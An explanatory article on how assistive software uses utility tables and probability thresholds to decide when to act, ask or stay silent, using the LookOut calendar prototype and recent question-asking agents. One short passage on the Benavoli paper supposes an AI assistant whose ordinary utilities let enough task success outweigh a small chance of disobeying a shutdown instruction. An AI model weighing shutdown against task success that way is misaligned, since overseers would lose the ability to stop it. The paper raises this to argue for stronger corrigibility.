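# Utility functions for the average user: how automated systems value outcomes and how those values are elicited and checked

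## How a system decides from a table of values

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome of a decision, with higher numbers for outcomes that are better for the person concerned. Software that acts on people's behalf needs these numbers when it cannot be sure what a person wants, and designers usually choose them to suit a typical user. An early example is LookOut, a research prototype that Microsoft Research built in the late 1990s for the Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated how likely the user was to want the calendar. It could then open the calendar unasked and draft an appointment, ask the user first, or do nothing. Eric Horvitz explained the reasoning behind that choice in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999).

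Suppose a user receives the message "How about lunch on Thursday?", an example from Horvitz's patent on the method (reproduced on uspto.report). LookOut can enter "Lunch with Bob" at noon on Thursday, which saves the user from opening the calendar, finding the day and typing in the details. If the user doesn't intend to have lunch with Bob, the calendar window interrupts their reading and they have to close it. LookOut has to decide whether to act before it can know if the user wants the lunch.

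### Choices, states and joint outcomes

How well things go depends on what the system does (its choice) and on a fact it cannot observe directly (the state of the world). Here the state is whether the user wants the calendar. Horvitz writes A for acting and ¬A for not acting, G for the state in which the user has the goal and ¬G for the state in which the user does not. A joint outcome is a pair of a choice and a state, such as "opened the calendar, user did not want it". *Utility-Based Abstraction and Categorization* (Horvitz and Klein, 1993) defines an outcome in the same way and assigns the utility to the pair. Opening the calendar therefore has one value if the user wants it and another if the user doesn't.

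Two choices and two states make four joint outcomes. Horvitz puts their utilities on a scale from zero to one. The values below are invented for illustration.

| | User wants the calendar (G) | User does not want it (¬G) |
|---|---|---|
| System opens it (A) | u(A,G) = 1.0 | u(A,¬G) = 0.2 |
| System does nothing (¬A) | u(¬A,G) = 0.4 | u(¬A,¬G) = 0.8 |

Welcome help is the best outcome, and an unwanted window is the worst. Failing to help when the user wants it gets 0.4, since the user can still open the calendar by hand.

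Tables like this grow quickly because every choice needs a value in every state. Horvitz and Klein describe a rubbish-collecting robot with four actions and six kinds of location, which gives 24 joint outcomes. They also describe a utility model for diagnosing and treating lymph-node disease that covers 3,600 outcomes.

The system also needs a probability for each state. Horvitz's team trained a text classifier, a program that learns to sort messages from labelled examples, on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling and half not. For each new message, the classifier outputs the probability that the user wants the calendar, given the evidence in the message. Horvitz writes this probability as p(G|E), shortened here to p. "The next departmental meeting will be held at 5 P.M. on October 23" would get a high p, and a note wishing Bob luck in a new venture would get a low one.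 According to the patent, a message to one person should typically get a higher p than a message to a large group.

The expected utility of a choice is the sum of its utilities in each state, each multiplied by the probability of that state:

EU(A) = p · u(A,G) + (1 − p) · u(A,¬G)

EU(¬A) = p · u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) · u(¬A,¬G)

With p = 0.6, opening the calendar has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, and doing nothing has 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the system should open the calendar. With p = 0.3, the figures are 0.44 and 0.68, so it should do nothing.

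This procedure needs numbers that meet a stricter standard than star ratings do. A utility, in the technical sense, is a number for how good an outcome is for someone, chosen so that probability-weighted averages rank uncertain options correctly. In *On the Utility of Decision-Theoretic Hidden Subdialog*, Paek and Horvitz trace the rule of picking the highest expected utility to the axioms of utility theory, which are assumptions about what makes preferences under uncertainty consistent. If a user's preferences satisfy the axioms, suitable numbers exist, but a particular designer may not have found them.

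### From four numbers to one threshold

LookOut does not need to work out both sums for every message. Subtract the second expected utility from the first and group the terms by state:

EU(A) − EU(¬A) = p · [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] − (1 − p) · [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

The first bracket is the gain, g: how much better acting is than not acting when the user wants the action. The second is the loss, l: how much worse acting is when the user does not. The difference is then p·g − (1 − p)·l. Acting and not acting are equally good when this is zero:

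p · g = (1 − p) · l

p · g + p · l = l

p* = l / (l + g)

Acting has a higher expected utility than doing nothing exactly when the probability is above the threshold p*. In the example table, g = 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 and l = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so p* = 0.5. If the unwanted window were rated at the bottom of the scale, u(A,¬G) would fall from 0.2 to 0, the loss l would rise to 0.8, and p* would rise to 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57.

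The derivation assumes that g and l are both positive. If acting did no harm even to users who did not want it, l would be zero or less and the system could always act. If acting never helped, g would be zero or less and the system should never act. When both are positive, p* depends only on the ratio of g to l, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. More generally, utilities can be rescaled without changing the decision.

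The same formula appears in the theory of medical decision-making. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, in which a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. B is the benefit of treating a patient who has it, and H is the harm of treating one who doesn't. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). Multiplying top and bottom by H gives H/(H + B), which is l/(l + g) with H in place of l and B in place of g.

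Djulbegovic and colleagues also point out a way to misuse the formula, which requires each utility to stay the same whatever the probability is. Doctors sometimes define a disease by the events that treatment should prevent, as with recurrent blood clots. The calculation then counts those events twice, once in the probability and once in the utilities. The equivalent mistake in LookOut would be to lower u(A,G) because a message looked only vaguely like an invitation, when p already accounts for that doubt.

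### Asking first

A question bothers the user, but usually less than an unwanted window does. Horvitz adds asking as a third choice, D for dialogue, with its own two utilities. Let u(D,G) = 0.85, because the user gets the calendar after a short delay to say yes. Let u(D,¬G) = 0.6, because having to say no to a calendar they didn't want is worse for the user than the system doing nothing (0.8) but better than the window opening (0.2).

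The earlier derivation works for any pair of options. Compared with doing nothing, asking gains 0.85 − 0.4 = 0.45 when the user wants the calendar and loses 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 when the user does not, so the threshold between doing nothing and asking is 0.2/0.65, or about 0.31. Compared with asking, acting gains 1.0 − 0.85 = 0.15 and loses 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the threshold between asking and acting is 0.4/0.55, or about 0.73. LookOut would do nothing when the probability that the user wants the calendar is below 0.31, ask when it is between 0.31 and 0.73, and act when it is higher.

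The policy no longer uses the old threshold of 0.5. At that probability, acting and doing nothing are each worth 0.6 and asking is worth 0.725, so asking is most useful where the other two options are equally good. Doctors have a similar middle option, which is to order a diagnostic test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for choosing between withholding treatment, testing and treating.

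Asking is not always worthwhile. Paek and Horvitz, who worked on spoken dialogue systems, observe that a first request to repeat something burdens a user very little, but that by the second or third the burden seems to grow faster and faster. If one earlier question lowers both utilities for asking by 0.1, to 0.75 and 0.5, the range of p in which the system should ask shrinks to between 0.46 and 0.55. If both fall by another 0.1, the range disappears. At p = 0.5 asking is then worth 0.525, less than either alternative, so the system goes back to a single threshold at 0.5.

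Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, prove the general version for any finite number of options and name Horvitz's three-way analysis as one instance. Each option's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against p, and the best policy chooses the option whose line is highest. The choice can change only where two lines cross, and an option whose line is never highest is never chosen. They also show that as p rises, the system moves through the options in a fixed order and never back if each option's line has a slope at least as large as the one before it. The example meets this condition because, from p = 0 to p = 1, the value of silence falls by 0.4, the value of asking rises by 0.25 and the value of acting rises by 0.8.

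### How context changes the values

The four or six utilities can change with circumstances, even for the same user, and Horvitz gives several examples. A user deep in another task is bothered more by an unwanted window, which lowers u(A,¬G). A bigger screen raises u(A,¬G), since an unwanted calendar is less likely to cover what the user is looking at. A user in a hurry loses more when help fails to appear, which lowers u(¬A,G). The table below shows the thresholds that result from invented values for these shifts, with the utilities of asking held at 0.85 and 0.6.

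| Situation | Change | p* without asking | Ask above | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | none | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| User absorbed in another task | u(A,¬G) from 0.2 to 0 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| User in a hurry | u(¬A,G) from 0.4 to 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Larger screen | u(A,¬G) from 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

Each change moves only the thresholds that involve the altered outcome. For the absorbed user, LookOut starts asking at the same probability as before but needs a higher one to act unasked. This is probably too simple, because someone who is concentrating will also mind being asked. If u(D,¬G) also falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the threshold for asking rises to 0.47 and the threshold for acting drops back to 0.73. A designer who adjusts one value in the table but overlooks a related one can therefore get the direction of a change wrong.

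An offer of help is also worth less if it arrives while the user is still reading than if it arrives a few seconds later. Horvitz's team measured how long several users spent on a message before they opened the scheduling tools by hand, and found that the delay grew with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve. Horvitz suggests either making the utilities depend on time or holding back the offer until the user is likely to be ready.

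The stakes also affect the decision. Paek and Horvitz compare two questions that a spoken help system might ask a user, one about viewing the next email and one about wiping a computer for a clean installation. Mishearing the first answer is easy to correct, but mishearing the second is nearly irreversible. If a mistaken installation has a very low utility, the same rule requires far more certainty before acting, without needing a special case.

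Designers can also change the values by changing the software. LookOut kept an icon on screen that users could click when the system had failed to offer help, and in one of its modes a user could send the assistant away by saying "not now". The icon raises u(¬A,G), because the user can get the missed help with one click. Easy dismissal raises u(D,¬G), because the user can get rid of an unwanted question sooner. Since the values depend on the interface as well as the person, a redesign can make the table out of date even if the person's tastes have not changed.

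### What a threshold set by hand implies

Many systems have no utility table. Somebody picks a cut-off, and the software acts above it. LookOut allowed this as well: users could enter the two thresholds directly. The patent uses 0.4 for asking and 0.7 for acting as an example. Horvitz remarks that such thresholds still imply an expected-utility model, and the formula for p* shows which one. Rearranged, it reads

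l / g = p* / (1 − p*)

The right-hand side is the odds at the threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* applies this to a man deciding whether to have a biopsy for prostate cancer. If he would agree to a biopsy at a risk of 20% or more and refuse at any lower risk, the odds are 0.2/0.8, or one to four. He is implicitly treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

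The same arithmetic applies to a wary user in the patent who wants no automatic appointments unless the probability is over 90%. This cut-off separates acting from asking, so the ratio compares those two. Odds of nine to one mean that the user considers the extra harm of an unwanted appointment, compared with an unwanted question, to be nine times the benefit of skipping the question when the appointment is welcome. A more trusting user's cut-off of 70% implies a ratio of about 2.3, and the threshold of 0.73 in the invented table above implies about 2.7.

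We can recover only this ratio from a threshold, not the sizes of g and l. Utilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7 for u(A,G), u(A,¬G), u(¬A,G) and u(¬A,¬G), respectively, give g = l = 0.2 and the same p* of 0.5 as the original table, although the stakes are much lower.

There is also some reason to doubt the inference itself, because it assumes that people choose cut-offs by expected utility. Djulbegovic and colleagues write that doctors have made little use of the classic threshold model because its thresholds often look implausibly far from the ones seen in practice. One explanation they offer is that people often violate expected-utility theory. A user who types in 90% may hold the nine-to-one view, or may just like a cautious round number. Either way, the implied ratio is useful for asking the user whether an unwanted appointment is really that much worse.

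A fixed cut-off also does not adjust when the values change. Acting whenever p exceeds 0.5 amounts to assuming that g equals l for every user and every message, including the absorbed user and the one in a hurry. Tang and colleagues note that a fixed threshold on the probability of need is not guaranteed to be the best rule unless the other factors that affect the value of acting stay the same or the system accounts for them correctly. Paek and Horvitz object to hand-written rules on similar grounds. A rule such as "ask again if confidence is below n and the system has asked fewer than m times" gives no guidance on what n and m should be. A utility table does not make choosing numbers easy, but it bases the choice on how good or bad particular outcomes are for a user, which people can debate and test.

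### The default table

LookOut came with default utilities. Users could replace them with their own, and the system then recomputed its thresholds; otherwise, the defaults determined when the calendar opened. Such a default table is an average-user utility function, a single table of utilities that is meant to reflect a typical user and that a system applies to everyone. Some current AI agents still use this approach, such as the one in *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which offers help only above a threshold computed from the harm of false alarms and of missed help.

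Horvitz reports that LookOut's probabilities came from about 1,000 sorted messages and its default timing from measurements of users. Both could adapt to the individual as LookOut continued to learn from what its user did. Horvitz gives neither the values of the default utilities nor their source. Paek and Horvitz later described a tool with sliders for entering utilities, and proposed starting with models trained "at the factory" and refining them through use, but this leaves open what the initial utilities should be.

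A poor default causes wrong decisions only within a limited range of probabilities. Suppose a user likes to manage the calendar personally and hardly minds when the system stays silent, so u(¬A,G) is 0.8 instead of the 0.4 in the example table. For this user, g is 0.2, l is still 0.6, and the right threshold without the option of asking is 0.75. The default threshold of 0.5 gives the same decisions when p is below 0.5 or above 0.75, but between those values it opens the calendar when it shouldn't. At p = 0.6, by this user's values, opening the calendar is worth 0.68 and leaving it closed is worth 0.8.

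## Which features of the numbers are arbitrary

Adding five to every number in LookOut's default table would not change when the calendar opens, but doubling only the numbers that apply when the user wants the calendar would change it considerably. Anyone who fills in such a table, or tries to infer one from a user's behaviour, needs to know which features of the numbers reflect the user's preferences and which reflect only the choice of scale.

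### What the axioms fix

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the basic answer in the 1940s. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and their theorem applies to anyone whose preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms. Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Continuity means that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. Independence means that someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a mixture of X and Z to a mixture of Y and Z in the same proportions.

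For such a person there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks every lottery as the person does. Any other function that does the same has the form

u' = a·u + b, with a above 0

Changing every utility from u to a·u + b, where a is positive, keeps all lotteries in the same order. Because probabilities add up to one, each lottery's expected utility simply goes from EU to a·EU + b. Continuity explains why no other change is allowed. In the example table, missed help has a utility of 0.4, a quarter of the way from an unwanted window (0.2) to welcome help (1.0). The user must therefore find missed help exactly as good as a lottery with a 25% chance of welcome help and a 75% chance of an unwanted window. This is a fact about the user's preferences, so every correct scale must put missed help a quarter of the way from an unwanted window to welcome help.

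The table also gives 0.8 to staying silent when the user doesn't want the calendar, which is twice the value of missed help, but that ratio depends on the scale. If we rescale the table to run from 0 to 1, silence gets 0.75 and missed help gets 0.25, so the ratio becomes three to one although the user's preferences are the same. Likewise, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the ratio changes when we convert the temperatures to 68°F and 50°F. Rescaling does preserve ratios of differences, so the step from missed help up to silence is twice the step from an unwanted window up to missed help on both scales.

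Paek and Horvitz state the same rule for the utilities in their spoken dialogue system, so two designers could build the same system even if one scored outcomes from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 100.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes dropping two of the four axioms, completeness and continuity, for AI assistants that learn from people's choices. Someone who cannot compare two options but has to pick one may pick differently the next time, and an assistant that assumes completeness will then treat that person as irrational. The paper also argues that instructions to shut down should outrank any amount of success at a task. Continuity rules this out, because when utilities are ordinary numbers, enough success always outweighs a small enough chance of disobedience. A calendar window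 hardly raises either problem, but an assistant that can delete files might.

### A free constant in every state

The theorem assumes that the person can compare all lotteries, including ones that differ in how likely the user is to want the calendar. LookOut never makes that kind of comparison, because the user wants the calendar with the same probability p whether or not LookOut opens it. The numbers can therefore be changed in a second way without affecting LookOut's choices.

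Suppose a designer adds a constant c to both outcomes in G, the state in which the user wants the calendar. The expected utilities of opening it and of doing nothing both rise by p·c, so the difference between them stays the same for any p. The designer can also add a different constant to both outcomes in ¬G without changing any choice. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, calls a representation with this freedom "jointly cardinal", meaning that all states share one positive multiplier but each has its own additive constant.

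We can now count the numbers that matter. A table with n choices and m states has n·m entries. The constants account for m of them and the shared multiplier for one more, which leaves

n·m − m − 1 = (n − 1)m − 1

With two choices and two states, the only number that matters is the ratio l/g. If LookOut can also ask, the table has six entries, but only three numbers matter. These correspond to the thresholds between each pair of options (0.31, 0.50 and 0.73 in the example). For Horvitz and Klein's rubbish-collecting robot, the 24 numbers reduce to 17.

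The table below applies several changes to the original example.

| Change | u(A,G) | u(A,¬G) | u(¬A,G) | u(¬A,¬G) | g | l | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Multiply everything by 10 and add 5 | 15 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 6 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Add 3 to both outcomes in G | 4.0 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Double both outcomes in G | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
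| Square everything | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

Adding 3 to both outcomes in G changes the order of the four outcomes, so missed help (3.4) now ranks above silence when the user doesn't want the calendar (0.8). LookOut still behaves as before, because it never chooses between a message that calls for the calendar and one that doesn't. Squaring the utilities keeps the four outcomes in their original order but moves the threshold, because it changes the ratio of l to g.

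A designer can use this freedom to assign 0 to doing nothing in both states and 1 to welcome help, which leaves only the value of an unwanted window, −l, to choose.

The constants cancel only because opening the calendar has no effect on whether the user wanted it. Grant and Karni (2002), in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*, describe a case where they don't. A concert producer hires an agent, who can run a narrow or wide advertising campaign. With a narrow campaign, demand is equally likely to be low, moderate or high. A wide campaign rules out low demand but takes more effort from the agent. The agent envies the producer, so he gets one extra unit of utility if demand is moderate and two if it is low, whatever the fee.

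The producer doesn't know this and offers $36 if demand is moderate or high and nothing if it is low, which should be just enough to make the wide campaign worthwhile for the agent. But with the extra units counted, the narrow campaign is worth 4 to the agent and the wide one 3.5, so the agent runs the narrow one. The producer's expected profit is then $86 instead of the $114 it had planned on.

The same thing can happen with an assistant whose suggestions influence what people want. Suppose a prompt raises the probability that a user wants a product from 0.3 to 0.5. Adding 1 to the value of every outcome in which the user wants it then adds 0.5 to the expected value of prompting and 0.3 to the expected value of not prompting. The designer therefore has to decide whether wanting the product is good for the user in itself, a decision that LookOut's table did not require.

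### Separating values from probabilities

Doubling the utilities in G lowered the threshold from 0.50 to 0.33. If the probabilities change to match, however, even this makes no difference to what LookOut does. In terms of the odds, p / (1 − p), the threshold rule is to open the calendar when

[p / (1 − p)] × (g / l) > 1

If we multiply the utilities in G by k, g is k times as large. If we also divide the odds by k, the product stays the same.

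The same rescaling works with any number of states, because each state contributes its probability multiplied by a utility. If p = 0.6 and k = 2, halving the probability of G gives 0.3. Adding the 0.4 for ¬G gives only 0.7, so both are divided by 0.7, which makes them about 0.43 and 0.57. With the utilities in G doubled, opening the calendar is worth 0.97 instead of 0.68, and doing nothing is worth 0.80 instead of 0.56. Both values have grown by the same factor, so LookOut makes the same choice.

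If LookOut opens the calendar too often, you cannot tell from its choices alone whether the designers overrated welcome help or the classifier overestimates how often people want the calendar. The developers can test the classifier separately by checking whether users wanted the calendar for about 60% of the messages it scored at 0.6. It is much harder to check the probabilities in a person's head.

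This is a problem for the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which tried to derive both a person's probabilities and utilities from their choices. Its central idea is that someone who would rather win a prize if event E happens than if event F happens must consider E more likely. The inference holds only if the prize is worth the same to the person in either case.

Robert Aumann objected to this in a letter to Savage, recounted in *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory* (Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2022). A man's beloved wife needs a dangerous operation, and he thinks she has an even chance of surviving it. He can bet $100 on her survival or on the toss of a coin. He may well prefer to bet on her survival, because the money would be almost worthless to him without her. An observer using Savage's method would wrongly conclude that he thinks she will probably live.

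Savage's axioms exclude some cases of this kind, such as preferring a fur coat to a short-sleeved shirt in cold weather and the shirt to the coat in hot weather. But they allow the value of every prize to halve in one state, because the order of the prizes stays the same. Karni concludes that treating a prize as equally valuable in every state is a convention that no choice can test.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 how much can depend on that convention. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) adapts their two-currency example. Suppose a person is indifferent between winning a pound if E happens and winning a pound if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that a pound is worth the same either way will infer that the person gives E a probability of 1/2. Now suppose a euro will be worth one pound if E happens and two pounds if it doesn't. Offered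 the same bets in euros, the person will prefer to bet against E. An observer who assumes that a euro is worth the same either way will infer a probability of 1/3 for E. The person's beliefs are the same in both cases, and the observers differ only in which currency they treat as constant.

No outcome in LookOut's table occurs in both states, so nothing can be held constant across them. For example, "Opened the calendar, user did not want it" can happen in only one of them.

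Grant and Karni accept that none of this matters for describing one person's decisions, since these depend only on the product of probability and utility. It matters when someone else relies on either factor alone. In another version of the concert example, the agent's envy makes each unit of pay count 1.5 times as much at moderate demand, and 2.5 times as much at low demand, as it does at high demand. The agent considers all three levels of demand equally likely, but the producer infers probabilities of 50% for low, 30% for moderate and 20% for high. As before, the producer designs a contract for the wide campaign but gets the narrow one.

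An assistant does something similar when it combines a user's values with its own probabilities. Suppose a user is exactly undecided about whether LookOut should open the calendar for messages from a certain colleague. The user thinks a third of these messages call for it and considers g to be twice l. A designer who assumes that g equals l will infer that the user puts the proportion at a half. Both accounts fit the user's choices equally well. If the classifier then finds that the true proportion is 40%, the calendar should open according to the user's real values, which set the threshold at 1/3, but the designer's reconstruction would keep it closed because it sets the threshold at 1/2.

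The economist Jacques Drèze argued in reply that choices can reveal more when people have some influence over which state occurs. The husband, for example, could show how much his wife's survival matters to him by paying for a better surgeon. *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, a survey by Dreze and Rustichini (2000), reports that choices identify the probabilities if the person can shift them in enough different ways, but not if the person has no influence over the state. Baccelli argues that influence is not sufficient in general, and the proof in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* also assumes that a state affects the value of outcomes in the same way whichever option the person chooses. Drèze's reply is of little use for lunch invitations, since users rarely influence whether a message calls for the calendar.

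Karni and Schmeidler's solution is to add hypothetical choices, and *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) gives a general version of it. Besides choosing among real bets, the person ranks imaginary lotteries over combinations of a prize and a state, such as a 30% chance of "wife survives, $100" and a 70% chance of "wife dies, nothing". Because the probabilities in these lotteries are given, the ranking depends only on the person's values. Once those are known, the person's beliefs can be inferred from the real bets.

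A 1983 version by Karni, Schmeidler and Vind used only imaginary lotteries that shared one fixed set of probabilities for the states. According to *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, the beliefs derived from this version depend on which fixed probabilities the theorist picks, while the version with unrestricted lotteries avoids this.

A strict follower of Savage would count only choices with real consequences, not answers to hypothetical questions. A designer has less reason to be strict, and can ask users about imaginary cases as well as watch what they do.

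Benavoli and colleagues learn a single utility for each whole option instead of separating probability and utility. In their example, an assistant learns these utilities from an employee's choices to help an online shop decide whether to refund a customer at once, refuse, or ask for the product back first. This avoids the untestable assumption that an outcome has the same value in every state. But if the employee overestimates how often customers lie, the learned utilities include that mistake, and the assistant has no separate probability to correct.

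### Ratings from 1 to 7

Users could fill in the table by rating each outcome from 1 to 7, which seems easy. Suppose a user gives 7 to welcome help, 6 to silence when the calendar isn't wanted, 3 to missed help and 2 to an unwanted window. If these ratings were utilities, g and l would both be 4 and the threshold would be 0.5.

But the rating question doesn't involve probability, and utilities have to predict choices between lotteries. If the ratings are utilities, an outcome rated 4 must be as good as a coin toss between one rated 1 and one rated 7, a comparison the user may never have thought about. Suppose this user, when asked, considers silence as good as a 95% chance of welcome help and a 5% chance of an unwanted window, and missed help as good as a 60% chance of welcome help and a 40% chance of an unwanted window. The utilities are then 1 for welcome help, 0.95 for silence, 0.6 for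 missed help and 0 for an unwanted window, so g is 0.4, l is 0.95 and the threshold is 0.70. The threshold calculated from the ratings was therefore wrong, even though the ratings put the outcomes in the right order.

Utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense reflect a person's caution about risk, which ratings spaced evenly by satisfaction need not do. Economists after 1920, among them Frisch, Lange and Alt, worked out axioms for comparing differences between preferences without any gambles. But someone may find two steps equally satisfying and still refuse to risk one for an even chance of the other.

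Users may also not keep to one scale. When they imagine wanting the calendar, they may use 7 for the best result with that kind of message, and when they imagine not wanting it, they may use 7 for the best result with the other kind. For every user who stretched both scales from 1 to 7, g and l would both be 6 and the threshold would be 0.5. The slider tool that Paek and Horvitz describe carries a similar risk, because it shows a separate page for each thing the user might intend. Designers who use it have to make sure that an inch of slider represents the same difference in value on every page. One user's 6 may also not mean the same as another's, which matters if a designer averages their ratings.

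### Whether a ranking would be enough

One could argue that a system needs only a ranking of outcomes, since so much about the numbers is arbitrary. We can test this by comparing two users who rank the four outcomes identically.

| | Welcome help | Silence, not wanted | Missed help | Unwanted window | g | l | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
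| Second user | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.82 |

At p = 0.7, opening the calendar is worth 0.76 to the first user and doing nothing is worth 0.52, so LookOut should open it. For the second user, opening it is worth 0.70 and doing nothing is worth 0.83, so LookOut should leave it closed. No rule based only on the ranking can be right for both users, because the ranking is compatible with any threshold for p between 0 and 1. The threshold approaches 1 if missed help and silence are both almost as good as welcome help, and it approaches 0 if both are almost as bad as an unwanted window.

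The objection is right about some decisions. A ranking of the options in each state is enough if the system knows the state, or if one option is better in every state. A system with two options can also choose between them using a single stored threshold, but that threshold contains exactly the information about l/g that the ranking lacks.

Stored thresholds are less useful when the options change. Suppose LookOut stores the patent's thresholds of 0.4 for asking and 0.7 for acting, and a later version of the software can no longer ask. Doing nothing is still best below 0.4, and acting is still best above 0.7, so the new threshold between them must be somewhere from 0.4 to 0.7. The two old thresholds do not determine where, but a utility table does, because it also records how much better one outcome is than another.

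## Values chosen by the designer

Someone has to choose the numbers in a utility table. Horvitz did not explain where LookOut's defaults came from, and the designers of current AI agents mostly rely on their own judgement. A system's decisions often depend heavily on a single exchange rate, the amount of a benefit, such as task success, that offsets one unit of a harm, such as an interruption.

*PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that follows a user's activity as a stream of text. At each step, the assistant stays silent, offers a quick explanation, or searches its records about the user to prepare fuller help. Its goal is to maximize the benefit of its help minus λ times the penalty for intruding, added up over time. Doubling λ makes every intrusion count twice as much against the same help. Tang and colleagues use separate weights for interruptions, questions, mistaken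 actions and loss of privacy, and another for long-term benefit to the user. This distinguishes harms that a single λ combines, but the designer has to choose five weights instead of one.

### When a question is worth its cost

Someone who tells an agent to book a flight to London usually leaves out the budget, the preferred time and how many stops are acceptable. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a rule for deciding whether the agent should ask. It first finds the action with the highest expected utility given what it knows now. For each answer the user might give, it then updates its probabilities and finds the best action again. The average utility of those later actions, weighted by how likely each answer is, minus the utility of acting now, is the value of information:

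VoI = (expected utility after the answer) − (expected utility now)

The agent asks a question if its VoI exceeds c, the burden that one question places on the user. If several questions qualify, the agent asks the one whose VoI exceeds c by the most, and it repeats the procedure until no question's VoI exceeds c.

In the calendar example, opening the window and doing nothing each have an expected utility of 0.6 at p = 0.5. If LookOut already had the user's answer, it would give welcome help half the time (1.0) and rightly stay silent the other half (0.8), for an average of 0.9. The answer therefore adds 0.3. The utilities assumed for asking are 0.15 lower than the 1.0 and 0.2 lower than the 0.8, an average loss of 0.175, so LookOut should ask. At p = 0.9 the answer adds only 0.06, which is less than the loss from asking, so LookOut should open the calendar without asking.

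In Dong and colleagues' agent, a language model estimates the probabilities and predicts the user's answers, looking one question ahead. The designers supply the utilities and c. One test used two versions of 20 Questions. A correct answer was worth 1 when the agent had to identify an animal from a list of 100, and 10 when it had to diagnose a patient with one of 15 diseases. Wrong answers were worth nothing in both versions.

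The table shows the results for Gemini-2.5-Flash and how many questions a success is worth at each cost. The researchers tried nine settings of the simpler rules at each cost and kept the best.

| Cost per question, c | Animal guess worth | Diagnosis worth | Score of VoI rule | Score of best simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 8.64 | 8.30 (ask until 90% confident) |
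| 0.02 | 50 | 500 | 7.72 | 6.88 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.05 | 20 | 200 | 5.01 | 3.65 (always ask five questions) |
| 0.10 | 10 | 100 | 1.38 | 2.28 (ask until 50% confident) |
| 0.20 | 5 | 50 | −0.96 | 0 (never ask) |

The VoI rule wins at the three lowest costs and loses at the two highest. With accurate probabilities, it would do at least as well on average as never asking, because it asks only when the expected improvement exceeds the cost. The negative score at 0.20 therefore suggests that the model overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues did find the model's probabilities less reliable for diseases than for animals.

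The size of the VoI rule's lead is uncertain when the penalty per question, c, is small. For the same model and games at c = 0.05, the paper's appendix lists scores of 4.05 for the VoI rule and 3.79 for the best simpler rule, a lead of 0.26 instead of 1.36. Simpler rules also beat the VoI rule in some tests with GPT-4.1. At c = 0.01, asking all 20 questions in every animal game and ten in every diagnosis scored 14.40, while the VoI rule scored 14.14. In an online shopping task at c = 0.05, never asking scored 0.54 and the VoI rule scored 0.52.

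### What the assigned values imply

At c = 0.05, a correct animal guess is worth 1/0.05 = 20 questions and a correct diagnosis is worth 10/0.05 = 200. A player should therefore be willing to use all 20 allowed questions for a guaranteed win, and a patient should be willing to answer 199 questions for a guaranteed correct diagnosis. A correct diagnosis is also worth ten correct animal guesses. Dong and colleagues chose the values 1 and 10 to make diagnosis matter more than the guessing game, and did not base them on anything players or patients had told them.

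The VoI agent sensibly asks more questions when the stakes are higher. In one diagnosis, an agent that asks until it is 90% confident stops after the ninth question with the wrong disease, irritable bowel syndrome, while the VoI agent continues to the thirteenth and changes its diagnosis to constipation. In an animal game with the same penalty per question, the VoI agent stops after the eighth question with the right answer, while the other agent continues to the seventeenth. But the values are still crude, because every wrong diagnosis scores zero. Mistaking appendicitis for constipation is therefore scored no worse than the reverse mistake, and neither is scored worse than giving no diagnosis.

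Dong and colleagues call their method "parameter-free". It spares designers from tuning a confidence threshold for each task, but it still needs the utilities and c as inputs. When they raised c from 0.01 to 0.05, Gemini-2.5-Flash asked an average of 4.2 questions per animal game instead of 8.5, and its accuracy fell from 28% to 15%. The same change hardly affected GPT-4.1, which went from 11.8 questions to 11.5. A designer therefore cannot tell how much the choice of c matters without testing it on the model in question.

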